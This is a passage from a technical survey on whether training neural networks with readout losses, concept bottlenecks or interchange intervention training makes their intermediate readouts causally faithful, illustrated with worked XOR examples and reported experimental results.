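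A readout loss fixes the directions in advance, which reduces this risk compared with searching for whichever direction works best, but doesn't remove it. A row of $W$ could still recover the value from a disconnected direction while also overlapping with a dormant one.

### When the test itself can be fitted

Researchers often don't know where the hidden state stores a value, so they train a map that rearranges the state into separate variables, then swap the values of those variables between inputs. The result depends heavily on which maps they allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different hidden states and that, for any given output, each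 layer has some state that produces it.

If the hidden state still identifies the input, a flexible enough map can compute what the algorithm would do and then select a state that makes the network do it. The map itself does the computation, much as an overly powerful probe could itself multiply four by three.

The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but their experiments also included networks that had not learned it. They used the same name-completion task and language models from the Pythia suite, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. With non-linear maps, even models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy. Linear maps came close to that only in the 410-million-parameter model at the end of training, after their accuracy had risen as the model learned the task. The proof does not guarantee that anyone could learn a suitable non-linear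 map from limited data, but the experiments suggest that it can be done in practice.

Limiting the maps to linear ones avoids this, but it assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly. A readout loss has an advantage over most interpretability work here, because the readout is itself a map chosen before the test, so nobody has to search for one. If swapping the directions it reads has no effect on the answer, the model does not use what the readout reads to produce that answer, whatever a more flexible map might find elsewhere.

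### Matched control models

The networks with random weights show why it helps to run the same test on a model that lacks the training under study. For a readout loss, the closest control is a model with the same architecture, data and number of updates, but with $\lambda$ set to zero. If its states pass the swap test equally well, the readout loss didn't cause the model to use the value. A second control could keep the loss but shuffle the step labels between problems, to check whether the labels need to be correct or any extra training signal would have the same effect.

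The control also needs the same number of positions, because extra positions can help even when they hold only filler. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, inserted filler, such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer. This raised the accuracy of the language model DeepSeek V3 on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. If a model with latent thoughts, such as Coconut, outperforms one without them, the gain could therefore come from the extra computation rather than the content of the thoughts.

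Even matched models can differ by chance between training runs, so one model of each kind is not enough. If the models differ in accuracy, it also helps to compare them on problems that both solve.

### Decoding the dots

Neither DeepSeek V3 nor Kimi K2, the other main model in the filler experiments, was trained to satisfy a readout, but Brauer and colleagues still recovered many of their intermediate values. They applied the logit lens to the hidden states at the dots, subtracted each token's average score across examples, and summed what remained. They then gave a second language model the 50 highest-scoring tokens, without the question, and had it guess the first model's intermediate values.

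*Reading Between the Dots* reports a success rate of 80% to 95% on three kinds of task in its ICML 2026 abstract, and 82% to 94% on four kinds in the longer version. Without the second model's help, the right values were among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of examples. Much of the difference came from context. For sums of two looked-up facts, such as the atomic numbers of two elements, the tokens included fragments of the elements' names. The second model identified both numbers in DeepSeek V3 82% of the time, but only 36% of the time when it was given only the numbers. The reported success rate therefore measures what a capable reader can infer from the states, which is more than can be read from them directly.

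The causal test used the key-value cache, the stored information that later positions read through attention. For sums with one looked-up fact, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, Brauer and colleagues paired questions that had the same added number but different facts. They copied the cache at the dots from one run, the donor, into the other. The donor's answer rose from a typical rank of 96 among all possible tokens to rank 11, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, the rank improved from 236 to 15, but the model gave the donor's answer only 6% of the time. Another 28% of its answers changed to something else.

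The dots therefore carry specific information to the answer, but the answer position can also attend to the question directly. A network that used both routes would show roughly this mixture of large shifts and few complete swaps.

The best evidence about location comes from the task of summing two facts. With 50 dots, the lens could read the first number at only 12 positions. Transplanting those 12 alone had 93% of the effect of transplanting the whole region, while transplanting the other 41 had little effect. So the answer depends on the same positions that the lens does. But the transplant replaced everything stored at those positions, so it doesn't show whether the answer depends on the particular directions that the lens reads.

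### Readable early in training, causal later or never

A readout can also be accurate long before it is useful for controlling a model. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. By step 1,000 of 143,000, a linear probe recovered the target value almost perfectly in every model. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was at least 0.990. The models' outputs took much longer to reflect the value. In the largest model, the output's AUROC was 0.52 early in training and passed 0.9 only at the final checkpoint.

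Xun then added the probe's direction to the hidden state and measured whether this made the model favour the right answer more. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was no different from that of a random direction. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the model favour the right answer less. The one clear improvement, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000.

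The paper's subtitle describes representations as becoming readable before they become causal, but its data show only that they become readable. At the last checkpoint, the probe's direction still had no reliable effect in any of the six models. The models may still have used the value, because it may be readable from many other directions, as Jiang's experiments demonstrate. In the two largest models, the measurement noise also exceeded the biggest effect anywhere in the study.

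Other work partly supports the delay. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares what a probe can recover from the whole state with what it can recover from the part that most affects the correct output. During training, the probe comes to recover more from the whole state than from that part in all five Pythia models with usable checkpoints. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, many layers reach a probe accuracy of about 100% by mid-training, while the average causal effect of intervening grows from 0.01 to 7.95 over training. Here readability does come before influence, subject to the paper's own warning about intervention size.

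None of these models was trained with a readout loss, which would presumably make a value readable even earlier. A high readout score partway through training is therefore not evidence that the model has begun to use the value.

### What a faithful readout should pass

No one test covers all three claims inside "faithful". For a model trained with a readout loss, a convincing case would include the following results:

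1. The readout is accurate on fresh problems, does much better than on control labels, and returns the value the model used even when that value is wrong.
2. Swapping the whole read state gives the predicted answer on pairs where the answer should change. Networks B and C fail here. If the value turns up at another position and swapping it there works, the model is like C, and the readout shows a value the model uses but not the copy it uses.
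3. Swapping only the directions that $W$ reads also gives the predicted answer, while equally large changes in random directions do not. Swapping everything else in the state should leave the value's effect on the answer intact. Otherwise a second copy may be doing the work.
4. Removing the value lowers accuracy by more than a random removal of the same size, and a newly fitted probe confirms that the value has gone.
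5. Matched models without the readout loss, or with shuffled step labels, do worse on the swaps. This is necessary only for the claim that the training made the readout faithful.
6. The swaps still work on kinds of problem that were absent from training, where a copy and the working value are most likely to disagree.

Failing the fourth test is the weakest evidence against the readout, because the model can still reach the right answer by a backup route after the value is removed. Failing the second or third is much stronger evidence against it if the readout is supposed to show the states that produce the answer.

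## Concept bottleneck models: the answer is computed from the readout

A concept bottleneck model closes off the other routes to the answer that XOR networks B and C used. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network in two. The first part, $g$, turns an input $x$, such as a knee x-ray, into a short list of scores for concepts that people have named, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. The second part, $f$, computes the label from those scores and receives nothing else:

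$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

The scores are the readout, and $f$ computes the answer from them, so if training can make a readout faithful, it should do so here. The readout can still be unfaithful, because $f$ may use information in a score other than the concept it is named after.

### Three ways to train the two parts

In *independent* training, $g$ learns to predict the concepts while $f$ learns to predict the label from their true values, and the two meet only at test time. In *sequential* training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from $g$'s predictions. *Joint* training adjusts both at once to minimise

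$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

where $y_i$ is the true label of example $i$ and $c_{ij}$ is the true value of its concept $j$. This is again an answer loss plus a readout loss. But the answer loss now reaches $g$ through the scores themselves, so it can push them to carry whatever helps $f$.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. The models graded arthritis from 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had rated, and identified 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

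| Training | X-ray grade, root-mean-square error | Birds, share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Same network, no concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the x-rays, but it raised the error in identifying bird species by 2 to 7 percentage points. Concepts were much easier to read from the bottleneck models, which got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on the network trained without concept labels. The lowest species error, 16.2%, came from a network that predicted the attributes as a separate output, so changing a predicted attribute has no effect on the predicted species.

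### One score that holds two facts

The three-bit XOR example shows how a bottleneck can go wrong. As before, $v$ is $a \text{ XOR } b$ and the answer $y$ is $v \text{ XOR } c$. Suppose that $v$ is the only named concept, so $f$ receives a single score $s$, and that nobody has provided a concept for $c$. Joint training could then arrive at

$$s = 0.05 + 0.8v + 0.1c$$

| $v$ | $c$ | Score $s$ | Answer $y$ |
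|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |

Rounding $s$ gives the right $v$ every time. If $f$ outputs 1 whenever $s$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9, it is also right every time, even though $v$ alone predicts $y$ no better than chance. The concept loss does little to prevent this. The gaps between the scores can be arbitrarily small, and the loss shrinks with them, as long as $f$ can still distinguish the four values. The network encodes the extra information in the later digits of the number the readout uses, rather than in directions the readout ignores.

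Researchers call this *information leakage*, meaning that a concept's score carries information about the label or other concepts that the concept itself does not. Swapping $s$ between inputs reveals it. Because $s$ carries $c$ as well as $v$, the network always returns the source input's answer, $v' \text{ XOR } c'$, while the causal model predicts $v' \text{ XOR } c$. The two agree on 32 of the 64 pairs. Networks B and C got the same score because they ignored the swap, whereas this network responds to it but gives the wrong answer whenever $c'$ differs from $c$.

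Replacing $s$ with the concept's true value, 0 or 1, lowers accuracy even more, from 100% to 50%. Neither value lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so $f$ always answers 0.

### Leakage in trained models

Two groups found this in practice in 2021. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained x-ray models whose bottleneck held one of the ten concepts. For comparison, they trained a predictor on the true value of that concept. The predictor's error was 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models' error was 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. A single score labelled "bone spurs" evidently carried much of the other information in the x-ray. Independent and sequential models were closer to the predictor, with errors of 0.56 to 0.79, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the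 only safe choice.

Leakage can occur without joint training, even though only joint training lets the label influence the scores. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image, and a model using only their true values should have been 50% accurate. A sequentially trained model reached 69%. Its first part had never seen the odd-or-even labels, but its scores reflected how much each image resembled a 4 or a 5, and that resemblance helped predict whether the digit was odd or even.

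A second experiment left out a concept that the task needed. The label was "yes" when at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had scores for only two of them. The true signs of those two determine the label when they agree, but both labels are equally likely when they differ, so predictions based only on those signs can reach at most 75% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.875. The joint model exceeded 90% accuracy and had an AUROC of 0.999. Each of its scores also predicted the sign of the third number, with an AUROC of about 0.75.

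Mahinpei and colleagues then added an unlabelled unit to the bottleneck, hoping it would take over the missing concept. It didn't do so reliably, and the two named scores still predicted the third sign, with AUROCs of about 0.68 and 0.69.

A score may also be correct but depend on the wrong parts of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels affected the score for wing pattern and found that the maps covered the whole bird, even with independent training. They acknowledge that the mapping methods may be at fault, so this is weaker evidence than the error rates.

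### Hard concepts and what they cost

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before $f$ receives it removes the later digits. These *hard* concepts stop the simplest leaks. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used synthetic tasks in which the concepts were uninformative about the label. Soft scores still gave high accuracy, but rounding them reduced it to about 50%, the level expected from uninformative concepts.

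Rounding works less well when there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of digit images and treated the side on which an image fell as a yes-or-no concept. One such concept predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 56% accuracy. A hundred reached 78%, or 92% with soft scores. None of these concepts meant anything, but together they described the image fairly well. High accuracy through a bottleneck is therefore poor evidence that the named concepts explain the label.

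Small errors in hard concepts can also add up to a large error rate in the final answer. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a test in which a model checks a sudoku board through 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A valid board must pass all 27. If each check has an independent 1% chance of failing by mistake, the model will reject about 24% of valid boards.

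Accuracy suffers most when concepts are missing. In the XOR example, a hard bottleneck that holds only $v$ can't do better than chance. Penalising leakage while keeping soft scores has the same limit. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a second prediction, from each concept's true value to its internal representation. Since $v$ can't predict whether $s$ will be 0.05 or 0.15, such a penalty would push the two scores together and remove the information about $c$. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes a looser approach, in which one model describes an image in words and a separately trained classifier labels the image from the description alone. This gives a much larger vocabulary than a fixed list of concepts, and the classifier's training can't alter the captions.

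*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice and that banning leakage makes the models too inaccurate to use. With only 22 of the bird attributes, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model with 500 extra unlabelled units beside the concepts identified 73.3%, and its concept predictions were about as good.

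The extra units form a *side channel*, and they bring back the problem that the bottleneck was meant to solve, because the answer can once more come from somewhere else. Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel may carry its own version of a concept, so that changing the named score no longer changes everything the network bases on that concept. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that leakage can be *benign* if the side channel holds what the concepts lack and each concept's own information stays in its own score. To encourage this, he adds the label loss that remains after replacing every score with its true value:

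$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y(f(c, z),\, y)\big]$$

where $z$ is the side channel's output.

The 73.3% model was trained this way, and it appears to use the concepts much as a bottleneck without a side channel does. For a typical species, it shared 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs with the independent model. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.5 with each other, while a side-channel model trained without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ shared only 2.0 with the independent model.

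Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network, picked 22 of its units, and trained it to give the right label when the true concept values overwrote those units. The units came to track their assigned concepts, with an average AUROC of 0.81, although no loss trained them to predict the concepts. They acquired their meaning because the rest of the network learned to respond to the true values. Overwriting the units during training is a simple form of training on interventions.

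### Correcting concepts as a causal test

Because $f$ depends on the scores, a person who notices a wrong score can overwrite it and see a new answer. Koh and colleagues proposed this mainly as a way for experts to improve the model's predictions. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Such a correction is also a causal test, much like a swap that uses the true value instead of one from another input. If $f$ uses a score as the score's name suggests, correcting it should make the answer more accurate.

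In one of their joint models, with $\lambda$ reduced from 1 to 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly increased the x-ray error. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give a starker case with two models for images of simple 3D shapes. Both models had concept and label accuracies of 1.000. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, the model trained with $\lambda = 0.1$ did as well as an $f$ trained on true concepts, but the one trained with $\lambda = 0.01$ fell 67 points short. There were essentially no wrong concepts to correct, so the replacement removed only the extra information in the scores.

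Parisini and colleagues regard a drop after correction as certain evidence of leakage, but they don't regard an improvement as proof that there is none. They are right about improvements, but their claim about drops seems too strong, because true values may differ from $f$'s training inputs as much as zeros differ from a later layer's. Koh and colleagues faced this problem with the birds, where $f$ took unbounded scores and no number obviously represented a true "yes". They used a value near the top of each score's usual range. Correction worked better in a version of the joint model where $f$ took probabilities, so that an exact 0 or 1 was a natural input.

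People will rarely correct every concept, and partial correction creates unfamiliar combinations of its own. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained side-channel models on 80 different sets of 50 bird attributes and corrected the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 lowered the average loss, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss at some point rose above its starting value. Adding a penalty for each correction that raised the loss reduced that share to 51.4%. The increases were mostly tiny. The worst increase averaged 0.0054 without the penalty and 0.0004 with it, compared with 0.0198 from full correction in models trained with neither $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ nor the penalty.

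Verghese and colleagues also prove that correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when Espinosa Zarlenga's condition on the scores holds exactly and his condition on the side channel is arbitrarily close to holding. This is because $f$ may have learned to rely on the relationship between the predicted concepts, including mistakes, and the side channel. Correcting a score while the side channel stays fixed breaks that relationship. Espinosa Zarlenga had already accepted that the two conditions alone can't make a model correctable, since that also depends on $f$.

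### Measuring leakage directly

Parisini and colleagues propose a score that does not involve changing the network. For concept $i$, it compares how much the learned score and the true concept each reveal about the label:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty in the label. In the XOR example, $v$ gives no information about $y$ but $s$ determines it completely, so the leakage score is 1, the maximum. A companion score measures the information one concept gives about another in the same way. Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between $\mathrm{CTL}$ and the accuracy lost under correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and when $\lambda$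 was above about 10, the models often learned the label poorly.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least related to the label and checks whether their learned scores predict the label better than their true values do. It illustrates leakage with a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helps it classify a person as male. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) offers another information-based measure, validated mostly on synthetic data.

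All of these measures need trustworthy concept labels, which are scarce. Of the 123 papers that Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed, 72 used the same bird photographs, whose attribute labels are noisy and sometimes missing. These label problems could make a leakage score too high or too low. For instance, a model that recognised wing colour better than the annotators did could look leaky, because its wing-colour score would predict the species better than the recorded label does.

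### Bottleneck language models

Language models need far more concepts than x-ray models do, so their concept lists are bound to be incomplete. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applied the design to text generation and to text classification, where it reported the same accuracy as an ordinary model. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), the method adds an unlabelled path beside the concepts and uses adversarial training to remove concept information from that path. Koh and colleagues had suggested this as one remedy for side channels.

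The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they built a library of over 33,000 concepts, labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with it, and placed a concept module between the transformer's last layer and the matrix that scores the next token. The score of each token $y$ is then an exact sum,

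$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is a residual that no concept accounts for. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller test models, the cost of the concept module did not grow with scale.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that the concept module supplies over 84% of the contribution to each token, and the module includes concepts that nobody has labelled. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* therefore overstates when it describes the design as forcing every prediction through human-interpretable concepts.

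Madsen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *causally* faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a concept's variable, and *semantically* faithful if the concept's description matches what the variable encodes. For example, a variable labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. Its listed contribution to a token would still be exactly right, but its label would be misleading. Placing a readout on the path to the answer guarantees that the network uses the readout's numbers, but not that what those numbers encode matches their labels. That requires separate evidence, such as leakage scores near zero and tests showing that correcting the readout improves the answers.

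The bottleneck's position also limits what it can reveal about reasoning. Steerling-8B's concepts come after all the transformer layers, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim to explain what happens inside them. If such a model solved the coffee sum in a single pass, it would multiply and subtract before it reached the bottleneck, so the concepts' contributions could account for the whole score for 8 without including the 12.

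## Readout heads compared with training on interventions

A concept bottleneck makes the answer depend on the readout by removing every other path from the input to the answer. An ordinary network can keep those paths if training penalises it whenever changing a hidden state fails to change the answer as it should. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* named this method *interchange intervention training* (IIT) and compared it with a readout loss.

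The paper calls training with the readout loss *multi-task training* and describes it as probing that may change the model. Its readouts are linear classifiers that predict intermediate values from chosen hidden states, like the step predictor of Ashuach and colleagues. IIT uses the same intermediate values and hidden states, but it swaps the states between inputs and trains the network to give the answer that the swapped-in value implies. The comparison therefore comes close to isolating the difference between training a network to make a value readable and training it to use that value.

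### From swap test to training loss

IIT starts from a causal model that solves the task. For the coffee sum, this model could multiply the price by the number of coffees and subtract the total from the payment. The designer then chooses an *alignment*, which assigns each intermediate variable to a set of hidden units, such as 50 units in a middle layer for the total. Because the designer fixes the alignment before training, IIT avoids the problem Sutter and colleagues found with flexible maps, which can match any algorithm to any network.

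Each training step performs an interchange intervention on those units and uses the causal model's prediction as the training label. Suppose the base is four coffees paid for with a £20 note and the source is five coffees paid for with a £50 note. The label is then 5, the base's payment minus the source's total, although the answers to the two original problems are 8 and 35. With the same symbols as in the formula for interchange accuracy, the loss is

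$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(C_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b),\; N_{H \leftarrow H(s)}(b)\big)$$

The gradient of the IIT loss starts at the answer and passes through the layers above the swap, which learn to use the state. It then splits at the swap, so the layers below receive gradients from both runs. The gradient of a readout loss reaches only the layers below the state being read. In the XOR example, networks B and C have zero readout loss, but the IIT loss would penalise them on 32 of the 64 pairs.

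The paper proves that if the IIT loss is zero, the causal model correctly predicts the result of every swap. The loss is a sum of non-negative terms, so if it is zero, every term is zero, and a term is zero only when the network and the causal model agree. The converse doesn't hold, because cross-entropy also penalises a network for being right with low confidence.

This guarantee covers only the pairs in the sum and the states in the alignment. Real training uses a sample of pairs and stops before the loss reaches zero. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a way to locate causal variables in networks, warns that high interchange accuracy on the tested pairs does not establish an exact match. The paper's experiments also train each variable separately, so the guarantee would not cover swapping two variables at once from different sources.

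### One update on a small network

The small network described earlier, which returns "true" when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, answers all four inputs correctly but agrees with the causal model on only 26 of 32 swaps, or 81.25%. An IIT update would train the network to correct the other six, but a readout loss would have almost nothing to correct. The first unit is at least 0.45 when $x_1$ is 1 and at most 0.05 when it is 0, so a threshold of 0.25 recovers $x_1$ perfectly. The same threshold recovers $x_2$ from the second unit.

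The update uses the failed swap from the earlier example, in which the units added up to 0.95, just below the threshold of 1. One gradient step towards "true" gives

$$h_1 = 0.501x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.551x_2$$

and the network now returns "true" if $1.023h_1 + 1.026h_2$ is more than 0.949. (The paper prints the weights of $h_2$ in the opposite order, which would not work.) After the same swap, the weighted sum is 1.078, so the network returns "true". All 32 swaps now agree with the causal model, and the answers to the four ordinary inputs are unchanged.

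The two weights of 0.05 remain, so each unit still carries a trace of the other input. The update raised the main weights and lowered the threshold until those traces no longer affected any answer. A state can therefore hold more than the variable assigned to it even when interchange accuracy is 100%.

### Pointers in images

The first of the paper's three experiments used MNIST-PVR, a task in which each image is a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer. The answer is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit otherwise. The training images never had a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, and the other two positions had similar gaps. The test measured whether a network could handle the missing combinations.

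The network was ResNet18, an image classifier. The alignment divided an early layer into quadrants and assigned each one the digit in the corresponding quadrant of the image. The paper also tried *data augmentation*, which swaps quadrants of the images themselves and uses the causal model to label the new images.

| Training | Accuracy, training images | Accuracy, test images | Interchange accuracy, training images | Interchange accuracy, test images |
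|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.1% | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Multi-task | 99.6% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| Data augmentation | 99.4% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT | 99.6% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| IIT without swaps between positions | 99.4% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| IIT and multi-task | 99.6% | 96.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |

IIT scores far higher than multi-task training on the test, but the comparison isn't quite fair because full IIT also copies states from one position to another. It can move a 2 from the bottom left to the top right, a combination that the training images lacked. Without those swaps, IIT fails the test almost as completely as standard training does. Data augmentation, which can also create the missing combinations, does well too.

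The scores on the training images are a better comparison. On those images, IIT without swaps between positions has an interchange accuracy of 99.5%. Multi-task training reaches 89.4%, about half a point above standard training, so training on the labels for all four digits did almost nothing to make the network follow the causal model.

That result is still little evidence about networks like B, whose answer takes a different route, because the aligned layer comes so early in ResNet18 that all the image information reaching later layers passes through it. The failed swaps probably have more to do with unfamiliar borders between quadrants from different images. Data augmentation, which trains on such borders, brought interchange accuracy to 98.9% without swapping any hidden states.

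### Commands and sentence pairs

The network has more opportunity to bypass the aligned states in ReaSCAN, the second task. It receives a command, such as to walk to a small red circle, and a grid containing several objects, and must output the right sequence of actions. The alignment divides the 75 numbers in the state at the object's noun equally among size, colour and shape. It also assigns the vertical and horizontal distances to the two halves of the state from which the network starts writing its actions. But the part that writes the actions can also attend directly to the command and the grid.

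The four tests used colour and shape pairs, size and shape pairs, directions, and action lengths that did not appear in training. In each cell below, the first number is accuracy and the second is interchange accuracy, both in per cent and averaged over three runs. A sequence counted as correct only if all of it was right.

| Training | New colour pair | New size pair | New direction | Longer sequence |
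|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0 / 44.3 | 41.7 / 35.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 5.7 / 0.3 |
| Multi-task | 76.9 / 68.4 | 39.5 / 45.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 9.1 / 0.2 |
| IIT | 74.1 / 70.6 | 65.7 / 65.2 | 0.3 / 5.2 | 10.2 / 4.8 |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.4 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 75.3 | 14.7 / 11.8 | 25.8 / 8.5 |

With new colour pairs, the readout loss raised interchange accuracy from 44% to 68%, close to IIT's 71%. Runs varied by several points, so this difference is too small to separate the two methods. A readout loss can therefore lead a network to use the states the readout reads, even when the network could compute its answer in other ways. With new size pairs, the readout loss helped much less than IIT.

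The gap is clearest on the longer sequences. The multi-task network got 9.1% of them right, but after swaps it followed the causal model only 0.2% of the time, so there is almost no sign that its correct answers depended on the aligned states in the intended way. The network trained with both methods got 25.8% right and followed the causal model 8.5% of the time after swaps, so adding IIT doesn't remove the gap.

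Neither set of results includes the readouts' accuracy. This is a serious omission for this question, because we cannot tell how often a readout gave the right value while the network did not use it.

In the third task, MQNLI, BERT has to identify the logical relation between two sentences. The intermediate variable was the relation between their verb phrases, such as "happily eats some stale bread" and "eat some bread". When this variable was aligned with a state in layer 6 or later, IIT reached nearly 100% on both accuracy and interchange accuracy, whereas earlier layers gave lower accuracy. Data augmentation also produced nearly perfect answers, but its interchange accuracy was very low. The paper discusses multi-task training on MQNLI only in combination with IIT, where it helped from layer 6 onwards.

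The data augmentation result suggests that a network's answers are an unreliable guide to its internal steps, even on carefully designed test data. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) proves a similar limit for a yes-or-no version of the pointer task. Any account of the network based only on observed inputs and answers, however many, mispredicts at least 36% of interventions, on average, for some network that fits those observations.

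Combining IIT with multi-task training gave the best accuracy in both tables. This makes sense because the readout loss trains the network to encode the right value, and IIT trains it to use the state that holds that value. But the answer could still depend on the free directions. If the aligned state held separate copies of $v$ for the readout and the answer, both losses could still be zero, because IIT swaps the copies together. To rule this out, training would also have to include interventions that swap only the directions that $W$ reads.

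### Parts outside the alignment

IIT never swaps the states that the alignment leaves out, so they can affect the answer in ways that the causal model doesn't describe. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, illustrate this with a network that computes $3x + 2$ using three hidden nodes, only one of which is aligned. One network of this kind adds up

$$h_1 = 3x + 2, \qquad h_2 = x, \qquad h_3 = -x$$

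with $h_1$ as the aligned node. Swapping $h_1$ always gives the predicted answer, because the other two nodes cancel. But copying $h_2$ from a run with $x = 4$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the answer from 5 to 8. If the two nodes stopped cancelling on some unfamiliar input, the network would give the wrong answer while $h_1$ still held the right one.

Their remedy, *strict IIT*, adds a loss for swaps outside the alignment:

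$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N_{U \leftarrow U(s)}(b)\big)$$

Here $U$ is an unaligned part of the network and $y_b$ is the correct answer to the base input. The network has to give that answer whatever value $U$ takes from the source input.

Gupta and colleagues trained small transformers with plain IIT and with strict IIT. Most of the causal models came from Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights. Every network reached 100% interchange accuracy on validation data. Swapping unaligned attention heads and feed-forward blocks changed many answers in the networks trained with plain IIT, but had little effect in those trained with strict IIT. The plain networks were therefore doing a good deal that their perfect interchange accuracy did not reveal.

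Strict IIT needs a more complete causal model. For the coffee sum, the alignment would have to include the payment as well as the total, because swapping an unaligned state that held the £20 would change the answer. Unaligned parts may still make a constant contribution, and nothing keeps it constant on inputs outside the task. When Gupta and colleagues set unaligned parts to their average values, the answers did not change, but setting them to zero sometimes had an effect. They accept that this may mean the networks don't entirely follow the intended programs, though setting parts to zero is an unreliable test.

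The networks are also very small, and each runs a single algorithm. Training can fail even at that size. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) applied strict IIT to 30 more programs, and only 8 of the resulting networks passed the paper's check that they reproduced their programs.

### Learning to pass the swap test

IIT trains the network on the same quantity that interchange accuracy measures. A high score after IIT is therefore weaker evidence than the same score from a network never trained on swaps, just as a readout's accuracy is weaker evidence after training with a readout loss. The network may have learned a way of handling swapped states that it doesn't use in its ordinary runs.

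This requires swapped states to differ from natural ones, and they usually do. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric reason in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from one state and the second from another can produce a point $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that repeatedly swapping single coordinates will eventually produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates.

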